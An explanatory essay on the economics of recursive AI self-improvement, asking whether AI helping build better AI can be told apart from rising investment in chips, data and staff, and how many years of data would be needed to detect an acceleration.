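# Would gradual AI self-improvement look like ordinary investment?

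## What self-improvement and investment mean here

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help with the research that produces better AI systems, which then help more. AI companies already use their own models for part of this research. Their spending on chips, data and staff also rises sharply each year, and that spending would produce better models even without AI's help. So when a company buys more chips, hires more people and has its own AI write code, and its next model is better, no one can tell from the improvement alone which of these caused it.

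Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has done all of them at once. It spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Our latest work* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic's headcount grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2024. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026).

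A clear answer would require an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could give research teams randomised amounts of labour and computing power, though they say this would be expensive. Without such experiments, researchers mostly rely on accounting. They estimate how much progress the extra inputs should have produced, subtract that from the progress they observe, and examine the remainder.

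### Three meanings of recursive self-improvement

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that better machines may keep designing better machines without an explosion if each discovery makes the next one harder to find, or if research stalls for lack of some other input.

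Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement", later recast Good's argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) as a question about the growth rate of "cognitive reinvestment". The economic vocabulary fits, since a machine that uses its intelligence to produce more intelligence is much like a firm that reinvests its profits. But people have used "recursive self-improvement" to mean at least three different things.

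In its loosest sense, "self-improvement" covers any technology that helps to improve itself. *From AGI to ASI*, a June 2026 paper on how AI might pass from human-level to far greater ability, comes close to this sense. It defines the process as AI facilitating its own research and development, with the improved systems then facilitating it further. Almost every technology meets the loose definition. Machinists cut the parts of new lathes on old lathes, and engineers design processors on computers that run on earlier processors, but this does not mean that lathes are about to improve explosively. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point about AI, that its growing share of participation in research does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process of improvement.

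Anthropic uses the term much more strictly, only for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. It states that its models have not reached that point. This definition specifies who does the work but not how fast the work goes.

Cunningham and colleagues prefer to ask about self-sustaining acceleration, which means that AI progress keeps speeding up even if labour, computing power and other outside inputs stop growing. Suppose a company froze its headcount and its stock of chips, and its algorithms became three times as efficient over the following year. If efficiency tripled again the year after, with headcount and chips still frozen, progress would be fast but steady. A smaller gain would mean progress was slowing, and only a larger one would mean the acceleration was self-sustaining.

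Full automation of AI research and self-sustaining acceleration can each happen without the other. Progress might slow as discoveries got harder, even if AI systems did all the research. It might also speed up a great deal while humans still did some of the work. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for overlooking the second possibility.

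Self-sustaining acceleration is the meaning most relevant to investment, because it refers to acceleration that would continue even if investment stopped growing. From here on, "recursive self-improvement" means the loop itself, however weak or strong. The open question is whether the loop has become strong enough to sustain an acceleration.

### Investment and what growth accounting leaves over

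In economics, investment means spending on assets that produce something later. Spending on chips, data centres, software and research qualifies. Buying existing shares in a chip maker does not, since it only changes who owns them. An AI company's research spending is therefore investment whether the money goes to people or to the chips on which its own models write code. Spending on AI coding has grown quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding by AI had risen 100-fold in six months, as Cunningham and colleagues note.

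Self-improvement and investment overlap. A company has to buy the computing time on which its AI does research, and better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) put the revenue growth of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised eightfold in 2026. Attributing everything to spending would miss that some current investment results from earlier AI progress.

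Economists have long faced a similar problem with whole countries. Their standard tool, growth accounting, splits output growth among labour, capital and a remainder, weighting each input's growth by its share of national income. Suppose output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 4% and hours worked by 1%, with a third of income going to the owners of capital and the rest to workers. Capital accounts for a third of 4%, or about 1.3 percentage points of growth, and labour for two thirds of 1%, or about 0.7, which makes 2 points together. Economists call the remaining point, which no recorded input accounts for, growth in total factor productivity, or the Solow residual, after Robert Solow, who set out the method in 1957.

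Part of the residual is technological progress, but it also includes every error in measuring the inputs. If workers become better trained and statisticians count only their hours, the effect of the training appears as productivity. The same happens when a new machine does twice the work of the old one but is recorded at the same value. In 1956, the economist Moses Abramovitz called the residual a "measure of our ignorance".

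To do the same subtraction for AI, researchers first need a measure of output, and AI capability has no natural unit. Single benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) are a poor substitute, because models go from failing nearly all of one to passing nearly all of it within a few years, or even months. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by combining many benchmarks into one scale. They gave each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumed that

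score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. They then fitted all the numbers at once to 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models that never took the same test become comparable through the other models and tests that link them.

The result underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI maintains and scales so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Anthropic keeps its own version. A score means nothing in isolation, but the gap between two models' scores is meaningful, as is a change in the slope of the trend. When the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of software task a model could complete. The scale also assumes that one number can describe a model, a simplification that Ho and colleagues admit is false.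 For example, Claude models beat the index's predictions on a coding benchmark and fall short of them on one that involves images.

Given a measure of capability, researchers estimate the gain in algorithmic efficiency much as Solow estimated his residual, by finding the gain in capability that growth in training compute (the computation used to train a model) does not explain. Suppose a company used four units of training compute for this year's model, and last year's methods would have needed twelve to reach the same capability. Algorithmic efficiency would then have tripled. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) puts the gain at about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2-fold to 37-fold. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) timed people doing consulting, data-analysis and management tasks with the help of AI, and found that progress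 in the models cut task times by about 8% a year. Growth in training compute explained 4.8 points of this. The other 3.5 were "effectively the Solow residual of AI production", and they included whatever the users had learned about working with AI.

### What ends up in the AI residual

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) argues that much of the measured gain in AI efficiency probably comes from better data rather than better algorithms. AI companies spend billions on data, so this is investment in the ordinary sense, but its effect shows up as efficiency because the calculation has a term for compute and none for data.

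The residual can also include compute. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities for 3% of the compute. The usual count leaves out the compute that went into the larger model, so this looks like a thirtyfold gain in efficiency. Tuning models to do well on benchmarks also raises measured capability, and with it the residual. Given these problems, it is not surprising that published estimates for the main phase of training have error bars stretching from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The author's best guess for training as a whole is 10-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

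*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) makes it harder to separate algorithms from investment. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues started from an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The key innovations they tested on small models accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and other innovations in the literature added less than another tenfold. That left more than 99% of the estimated gain unexplained.

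Much of it appeared when they varied the scale. Some innovations are worth more the more compute a company has. Moving from the older LSTM design to the transformer, which current language models use, gave a 6.3-fold gain in one comparison and a 26-fold gain with thirty times the compute. They extrapolate that this switch and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation is bold, since it goes from experiments at or below 10^18 operations to training runs of 10^23. But if it is even roughly right, a company could record rising algorithmic efficiency just by buying more chips, without discovering anything new.

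Even a perfect measurement of a gain in algorithmic efficiency would not show whether people or AI systems found the improvements. A thousand newly hired researchers and a thousand AI agents could produce the same gain, so telling them apart requires evidence on how the research was done.

### Uplift

One such piece of evidence is uplift, which is how much more a researcher or a whole company gets done with AI than without it. Estimates depend heavily on what counts as output. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but estimated that their work had become only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, objected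 that eight times the code is not eight times the research, but still concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic achieves. His conclusion relies on standard economic assumptions that some of his colleagues dispute.

When AI speeds up coding, research speeds up by less, partly because coding is only some of the work. If coding takes up half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times as fast, the whole job goes less than 1.8 times as fast, because the other half takes as long as before.

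A large uplift does not by itself mean that progress will keep accelerating. If a company's staff get twice as much done, its research effort rises once, roughly as if it had doubled its staff. For progress to keep speeding up, each better model has to raise uplift further, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of new discoveries. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the point where these two effects balance "recursive criticality".

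### Takeoff in capability and takeoff in the economy

Takeoff is the period in which AI capabilities, or the economic growth they cause, rise far above past rates. A slow takeoff lasts longer than a fast one. In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff in terms of how quickly world output doubles, and even his definition describes growth faster than any on record.

The definition includes "or" because capability and the economy need not take off together. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. Only the narrow ones drive the feedback loop. AI could therefore improve rapidly at optimising code, and at mathematics and other work that a computer can check, while remaining mediocre at the messier tasks that make up most of the economy. Progress on the first kind of work might spill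 over to the second, but the feedback loop doesn't guarantee it. Such a takeoff could easily show up in a capabilities index, since benchmarks tend to consist of tasks with checkable answers, but GDP might barely move.

Even AI with broad capabilities would face delays outside the laboratory. Anthropic, which has reason to play up the importance of its technology, writes that full recursive self-improvement would not imply an immediate change in industrial production or markets. It notes that learning what a drug does over decades of use would still take decades, however intelligent the AI. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years, even though models improved enormously in that time.

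Economic growth could also speed up without further progress at the AI laboratories. Anthropic expects major changes even if models never improve, because most firms have barely begun to use them. Output would then grow faster because businesses were adopting existing AI, and economists would be wrong to take that growth as a sign of self-improvement.

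## When self-improvement sustains itself and when it depends on investment

Economists had a model of technology that builds on itself long before AI could do any research. In 1995, Charles Jones proposed an equation for how fast researchers find new ideas:

Ȧ = δ L^λ A^(1−β).

A is the level of technology, and Ȧ is how much it rises in a given period. L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponents λ and β represent two kinds of diminishing returns, as Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). λ is at most one because researchers duplicate some of each other's work, so twice as many of them achieve less than twice as much. β is positive because researchers find the easy ideas first, and later ones take more effort.

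Cunningham and colleagues apply the equation to AI by letting A be algorithmic efficiency. They ask by what percentage Ȧ rises if A rises by 1% and the number of researchers stays the same. Economists call this percentage an elasticity.

Suppose efficiency has just doubled in a year. If the elasticity is 0.5, the next doubling takes 17 months and the one after that takes two years, so progress continues but keeps slowing down. If the elasticity is 1, every doubling takes a year. If it is 1.5, the next doublings take eight and a half months, then six, then just over four, so the acceleration is self-sustaining.

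In Jones's equation the elasticity is 1 − β, which is always below one. Studies of industries from farming to semiconductors have estimated it at well below one. Those industries kept improving at a steady rate because they kept adding researchers. If AI research works the same way, its steady progress comes from rising spending, and a hiring freeze would slow it.

With an elasticity above one, the doubling times in the example shrink so fast that they add up to only about 41 months, after which efficiency would be infinite. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this will literally happen. He also argues that such models make it look too easy, because they ignore how long each round of improvement takes. A company has to train each new AI model before that model can help with the next one. If this always takes at least three months, for example, efficiency is still finite on any given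 date, however large each improvement is, though it could be growing faster than any exponential.

### The core loop

In Jones's equation, the researchers are people. Cunningham and colleagues add AI capability, which rises with algorithmic efficiency and in turn helps researchers to improve algorithms. They call this the core feedback loop, and its strength is the product of its two elasticities. Progress accelerates without any growth in outside inputs if

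s + cd > 1,

where s is the direct effect of efficiency on the rate of discovery (Jones's 1 − β), c is the effect of efficiency on capability, and d is the effect of capability on the rate of discovery.

Suppose s is 0.5, c is 1 and d is 0.3. The total is 0.8. AI is improving itself, and progress is faster than it would be without AI's help, but progress still slows unless companies keep adding staff or chips. This case is the easiest to confuse with ordinary investment.

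The loop is strongest when AI does all the research. Ord shows that the research workforce L in Jones's equation then becomes the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency with which AI uses it. A therefore appears twice on the right-hand side, which raises its total exponent from 1 − β to 1 + λ − β. With compute fixed, progress accelerates if λ is greater than β.

The ratio λ/β, the return to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If the return is exactly one, even fully automated research only keeps up a steady pace. Researchers can estimate the return from past data by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, as long as both have been fairly steady. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, from the research group Forethought, did this for several fields of computing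 and concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which puts the return above one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares other estimates, with central values from 0.8 for computer chess to 1.9 for language models. Most of these estimates have uncertainty ranges that include one.

### The loops that run through spending

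Everything so far assumes a fixed amount of compute, but revenue from better models also pays for the chips and data that go into the next ones. Cunningham and colleagues say that this is self-evidently happening already at individual AI companies. With these economic loops included, their condition for acceleration is

cd/(1 − s) + yt + cyx/(1 − s) > 1.

Here y is the effect of capability on revenue, t is the combined effect of training compute and data on capability, and x is the effect of research compute on the rate of discovery. The first term is the core loop. The second covers revenue that pays for bigger training runs and more data, and the third covers revenue that pays for experiments and for running AI researchers. (The formula also works for a whole country, with GDP in place of revenue.)

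The second term can exceed one on its own. Suppose 1% more capability raises revenue by 1.2%, and 1% more training compute and data raises capability by 0.9%. Then yt is 1.08, and capability accelerates even if AI contributes only money and never contributes to research.

A mixed case seems more likely. With the earlier numbers, the core loop's term is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. If y and t are both 0.5, they add 0.25, and if x is 0.2, it adds another 0.2. The total is 1.05, so progress accelerates. If the company stops buying chips and data, only the 0.6 is left and progress slows. If it keeps buying them but bans AI from its research, only the 0.45 is left and progress also slows. The acceleration needs both self-improvement and investment, so neither can be singled out as the cause.

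The example also shows that whether self-improvement sustains itself depends on which inputs count as external. If a company buys chips with revenue from its models, those chips are part of the loop, and the acceleration sustains itself only while the company keeps buying them. The stricter test holds both compute and staff fixed, and only the core loop can pass it.

The economic loops may be weaker than the formula implies. Cunningham and colleagues assume that chips and data accumulate in proportion to revenue, but chips also need buildings and electricity. They note that local opposition helped to end at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. They also note that AI companies still get most of their money from investors rather than customers. For now, y partly measures how much a better model impresses investors, who could change their minds.

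Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model the general case, in which many research sectors make one another more productive and higher output pays for more research in all of them. Whether growth accelerates depends on the dominant eigenvalue, a number calculated from the table of elasticities between sectors. The threshold is one, as in the simpler model, but no individual loop has to reach it because the loops reinforce each other. In a simulation calibrated to recent AI trends, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of research in other sectors led to infinite growth within six years. The date is unreliable for the reasons Ord gives, but the simulation shows how much a small amount of automation in other sectors can add.

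Some economists expect the loops through physical investment to be stronger than the one through software. Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed the research on economies with full automation, find that machines able to produce more machines would dramatically raise growth by themselves, while machines that only did research might not. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives subjective estimates of the odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. But Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower, so a takeoff that relied on them would probably take longer.

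### How close the core loop is to the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues tried to quantify the core loop. They left out the economic loops, which would have required five more elasticities. For self-improvement to sustain itself in their model, the product of three factors must exceed one: the return to research, the research effort gained from extra capability, and the capability gained from extra efficiency.

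They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency had roughly tripled each year and they assumed research effort had too. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its relationship with training compute gives an elasticity of about 6.5, so tripling efficiency adds about seven points.

The threshold follows from these two numbers. With a return of 1, research effort has to triple each time efficiency triples, or the next tripling will take longer than the last. The seven points therefore have to make research three times as productive, which is roughly 15% per point in logarithmic terms, or about 17% with compounding. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so on these numbers the loop would sustain itself if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

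The actual gain has probably been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, engineers at Anthropic estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the core loop had a little over half the strength it needed.

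In a METR note about the paper, two of its authors call this calibration "very loose". The first row of the table gives their estimate, and each of the other rows uses the same formula with one figure changed.

| Change to the inputs | Gain needed per point | Gain achieved per point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold | 7% | 9% |
| Running AI researchers takes 5% of research spending, and its share of research compute grows 100-fold in six months | 22% | 9% |
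| AI makes researchers 1.4 to 2 times as productive instead of four times | 15% | 2–4% |
| The fourfold gain applies only to labour, which is a third of research costs | 15% | 3% |

The tenfold figure is Epoch AI's best guess for efficiency gains across all of training, and using it reverses the result. But some of those gains came from buying better data. If data spending counts as research effort, effort has also grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, and the return to research falls back towards one.

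They had no data on how companies divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI, so they assumed the total grew threefold. That may have been reasonable in 2024, the date of their efficiency estimate. Since then, OpenAI has reported a 100-fold rise in the share of research compute that goes to AI coding. The 5% in the table is only an illustration, but any large rise in research effort lowers the return to research unless efficiency also grows faster.

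The same rise could also strengthen the loop. When a company spends more of its research budget on running AI, each improvement in the AI affects more of its research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the gain per index point by multiplying that share of the budget by a factor of about 0.15 to 0.3, which measures how far better AI can substitute for more AI. If the factor is 0.3, the loop would reach the threshold once companies spent about half of their research budget on running AI, but if it is 0.15, even spending the whole budget would fall just short. The factor comes from a 2023 study and may well be out of date. If the reasoning is right, though, the strength of self-improvement depends partly on how companies invest.

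The fourfold uplift is the weakest input. It is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues themselves consider it very likely too high. The range of 1.4 to 2 comes from METR's survey of technical workers, who were also guessing. The last row uses an estimate that salaries are about a third of the cost of developing a model. If the rest is spent on compute, making staff four times as productive raises total research effort only about 1.6-fold.

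The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the gain per point has probably risen. Suppose the first eight points made researchers 30% more productive and the next eight accounted for the rest of the fourfold gain. The recent gain would then be about 14% per point, just below the threshold. So even if every other input is right, the loop could now be close to sustaining itself.

Tadepalli's calibration models what would happen as AI took over more research tasks while staff and compute stayed fixed. It separates the share of tasks AI can do from how much work it does per unit of compute. Both have to improve quickly. If AI only did more work per unit of compute, research would be held up by the tasks people still had to do. A company whose AI only learned new tasks would have to divide the same compute among more of them.

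Tadepalli estimated how fast AI takes over tasks using METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Each doubling of the horizon appears to automate about 60% of the research work that only humans could do before. This estimate relies on the strong assumption that AI research has the same spread of task lengths as the 96 tasks on which METR tests models.

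AI's share of tasks grew more than three times as fast as the model required, but efficiency grew only 1.07 times as fast as required, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. When Tadepalli varied all the inputs across their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of simulations, and uncertainty about efficiency mattered more than all the other inputs combined. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability. The model leaves out any shortage of compute for training or experiments.

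The two calibrations are compatible because Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop has been with people still doing much of the work, while Tadepalli estimates how strong it could become.

### Bottlenecks and growth spurts

A loop strong enough to sustain itself today may weaken later. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) says that an explosion is possible but that limits on compute and data may slow it down. Benjamin Jones (2025), who is not the economist behind the 1995 equation, finds that AI's effect on any field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow overall progress.

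In AI research, experiments could be one of those remaining tasks. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute on experiments in 2024, and only 10% on final training runs. Automated researchers could come up with ideas much faster than the chips could test them. This would matter less if better thinking could replace some of the experiments. Economists have tried to work out whether it can from changes in the relative cost of researchers and compute, but the results were inconclusive.

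Training compute could also be a bottleneck, because some algorithmic improvements only help in large training runs. In the most extreme case, a company with a fixed stock of chips would eventually gain nothing from better algorithms. But developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they knew their runs would soon get larger. If they were stuck with the chips they had, they might look for algorithms that suit small ones.

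A company can remove the junk from its training text only once, but it can keep making new practice problems for its models, and AI may get better at designing them.

METR has some direct evidence of diminishing returns. It had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train faster. Human work on this task costs roughly $2,500 per 1% speedup. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but had nearly stopped finding new ones after a few thousand dollars of spending. This was a single run on one narrow task, so it is weak evidence of how later models would do on AI research as a whole.

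Bottlenecks of this kind could produce what Cunningham and colleagues call growth spurts. Suppose 80% of the compute in a training run goes to a process that AI is good at improving, and 20% goes to one that AI can't improve at all. If AI makes the first process ten times as efficient, the whole run becomes 3.6 times as efficient. A second tenfold improvement to that process makes the run only about 1.3 times as efficient as it was after the first. However much AI improves the process, the whole run can't become more than five times as efficient as it was at the start.

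Spurts can also end because a process reaches its own limit. If the code that runs on a chip already uses half of the chip's capacity, better code can at most double the speed. AI is likely to help most with work it can easily check, such as making models run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model. During a spurt, though, the loop may actually exceed the threshold, and a year or two of data might look the same as the start of a lasting acceleration.

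### The sceptics

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, accepts that models are already improving themselves but expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. He calls this "lossy self-improvement". In his Interconnects essay of that name, he argues that AI is good at optimising a single measure, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. Most of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in gaining the last few per cent of performance without making the model worse at something else.

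He also doubts that a company could make good use of thousands of AI agents. A researcher can direct three or four of them, and some people can direct 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of one model also tend to come up with the same solutions. People will still decide which projects get the chips, because no company is likely to hand billions of dollars of compute to an AI.

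The models already account for some of this. Human researchers also duplicate each other's work, so historical estimates of the return to research include some of that loss. But they don't include the extra duplication among thousands of copies of the same AI, so Lambert's objection still holds for that part.

Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. Lambert would presumably reply that AI won't do so, since he expects it to get stuck on the broad, messy parts of research. In particular, he doubts that optimisation by AI will produce a new paradigm such as continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its release. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he agrees that current models lack basic learning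 abilities and are less productive as a result. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI might get past this limitation by discovering a method of continual learning while trying only to score better on benchmarks.

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, whose model Naam refers to, it would have to be less than twice as strong. A fairly modest change to one input is enough to produce this gap. If the 16 index points made research 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive instead of four times, their formula would give a five- to tenfold shortfall. Both results are plausible, given how little anyone knows about uplift.

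Naam admits that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. He wrote in September 2026 that there was no sign of acceleration, before METR reported one at Anthropic. The METR note gives many reasons why an acceleration might fade, but it presents none of the evidence for them as overwhelming and doesn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Even if Naam had been right about that, a steady trend would not have shown that AI was contributing little. He himself suggests that better AI may be needed just to maintain the current pace, because new ideas keep getting harder to find. In that case, the pace could stay the same while AI did more of the research every year.

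## How long a change in the growth path takes to show

If the feedback loop became strong enough to sustain an acceleration, nobody would notice at first, because the acceleration would start small and take time to build. People would then need enough data to tell it from a run of ordinary good years.

### Just past the threshold

Mikhail Burtsev's model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* gives an idea of how long the build-up could take. Suppose a company makes a discovery that puts its AI slightly ahead of where it would otherwise have been. The better AI speeds up later research, which adds to the lead. But the company has also used up one of the easier discoveries, which eats into the lead. Burtsev compares the two effects in a "recursive reproduction number", which resembles the number epidemiologists use for how many people each infected person infects:

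R = χa/σ.

Here a is how much a small gain in capability would raise research productivity if the company could use everything its AI produced. χ is the fraction of this that survives testing and gets into the next model, and σ is how quickly research gets harder as capability rises. A small lead grows from one generation of models to the next if R is above one and shrinks if R is below one. This threshold is close to the elasticity condition that Cunningham and colleagues derived, but Burtsev's model also includes the delay before an improvement helps with later research.

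When R is close to one, the lead grows each year at a rate of about

vσ(R − 1) / (1 + vσRτ),

where v is how fast capability is already rising and τ is the delay in years. Suppose vσ is 0.5 a year, the delay is half a year and R is 1.1. The top of the fraction is 0.05 and the bottom is 1.275, so the lead grows by about 4% a year and takes about 18 years to double. If the original discovery made AI research 1% cheaper than it would have been, the difference 18 years later would be 2%. The loop would have been self-sustaining the whole time, and nobody could have told from the pace of progress.

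These values are illustrative and unlikely to stay constant for 18 years. The half-year delay is Burtsev's assumption, and no one has measured the others. The doubling time depends heavily on how far past the threshold the loop is. If R were 2 instead of 1.1, the lead would double in about two years. The doubling time also depends on vσ. Burtsev's reference path, which reaches human-level AI in 2050 without feedback, starts with vσ at only about 0.08. At that rate, a lead with R at 1.1 would take almost 90 years to double.

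Spending more on research raises v, which doesn't appear in the formula for R. A company that does twice as much research gets twice as much benefit from its AI each year, but it also uses up the easy discoveries twice as fast. Extra research therefore makes a lead grow faster above the threshold and fade faster below it. In the example, doubling vσ to 1 cuts the time the lead takes to double from 18 years to about 11. Even with unlimited spending, the lead would take at least about 3.6 years to double, because each improvement takes half a year to start helping.

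Some spending probably does change R in practice. Burtsev notes that more computing power could make AI more useful in research, or let more of its work go into the next model. This fits Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that the loop gets stronger as companies spend a larger share of their research budget on running AI. But a company that simply does more of everything would speed up without getting closer to the threshold.

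The speed of progress alone doesn't show whether AI is amplifying its own improvement. A company with R at 0.8 that triples its budget will improve quickly for a while, whereas one with R at 1.1 and a flat budget may look as if nothing has changed. To find R, researchers would have to measure how much each generation of AI helps to build the next and how much harder research has become in the meantime, and they can't get either from the slope of a benchmark trend.

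Burtsev also simulated whole trajectories. Without any feedback, the simulated AI took 96 years to reach a level that stood for superintelligence. With feedback that never passed the threshold, it took 74 years. In another run, R rose slightly above the threshold of one and fell back well before the AI reached human level, and the AI reached superintelligence in 25 years. The exact times mean little, since Burtsev chose the values to produce different patterns. But the runs show that feedback below the threshold can still speed up progress, and that a brief period above it can keep the AI ahead long after R falls back.

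One company's records might not show the change either. Suppose two companies each get 0.7 towards R from their own improvements and 0.4 from the other's, which spread through published papers or staff who switch employers. Neither company would pass the threshold alone, but R for the pair is 1.1.

### How many years of data it takes

Suppose the acceleration has become large enough to affect the whole economy. Growth has averaged 2% a year, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, so about two thirds of years fall between 0% and 4%. If the average rises to 3%, a single year of 3% growth is very little evidence of the change, because the economy often grew that fast before.

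Averaging over several years removes some of the noise. The average of n years has a standard error of 2/√n points. By the usual rule of thumb, a change is clear once it exceeds two standard errors. The number of years this takes is

n = (2s/Δ)²,

where s is the standard deviation of annual growth and Δ is the change in its average. For a rise from 2% to 3%, n is 16. For a rise from 2% to 5%, it is about two. Halving the size of the change makes the wait four times as long.

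After 16 years the expected rise equals two standard errors, so the measured rise has only an even chance of being at least that large. The last column of the table shows how long it takes for that chance to reach 80%.

| Average growth rises from 2% to | Years until the expected rise is two standard errors | Years for an 80% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 64 | 129 |
| 3% | 16 | 32 |
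| 4% | 4 | 8 |
| 5% | 2 | 4 |

The 16-year figure depends on two generous assumptions. The first is that each year is independent of the last, but booms and slumps often continue from one year to the next. If the correlation between neighbouring years is 0.3, the wait rises to about 30 years. Recoveries that make up for lost output would instead shorten the wait. The second assumption is that economists know the old average exactly. If they have to estimate it from the previous 50 years, the wait rises from 16 years to about 24. With only 16 years of earlier data, the old average is so uncertain that no amount of new data would be enough to show the change.

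The calculation also assumes that growth jumps to its new level on a known date. Gradual self-improvement would presumably raise growth bit by bit. Suppose growth starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points a year. It would take about 18 years for the average since the rise began to be two standard errors above 2%, when the economy would already be growing at 3.8% a year.

The same formula applies to a capabilities index, where the time a change takes to show depends on how widely the scores of new models vary around the trend and how often companies release them.

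### Exponential or faster than exponential

A rise from one steady growth rate to another is relatively easy to detect. For a takeoff, it matters more whether growth has settled at the higher rate or will keep speeding up, and that is harder to tell.

Exponential growth has a constant growth rate, while in faster-than-exponential growth the rate keeps rising. Ord writes the simplest case as Ȧ = kA^r. If r is above one, A follows a hyperbola and reaches infinity at a finite date. If Ȧ = A log A, growth is doubly exponential, so A eventually overtakes every exponential but remains finite on any date. The table follows three economies that all start out growing at 3% a year. In the last two, the growth rate initially rises at the same pace.

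| Year | Exponential | Doubly exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 3.0% | 4.0% | 4.3% |
| 20 | 3.0% | 5.5% | 7.5% |
| 30 | 3.0% | 7.4% | 30.0% |

The hyperbolic economy becomes infinite shortly after year 33. In year 10, it is growing only 0.3 percentage points faster than the doubly exponential one, and annual noise of 2 points would hide that difference.

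Telling the hyperbola from the plain exponential isn't much easier. After ten years, the hyperbolic economy is about 6% larger than the exponential one, but random variation of 2 points a year also adds up to about 6% over that time. After 15 years the gap is about 16%, roughly twice the accumulated random variation. By then the hyperbolic economy is growing at about 5.5% a year and has 18 years left before the model breaks down.

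In practice the wait would be longer, because economists wouldn't know in advance that the exponential had a rate of 3% and would have to estimate the rate from the same data. The best-fitting exponential would be a little steeper and would remove much of the gap, because an exponential can closely fit almost any smooth curve over a short enough period.

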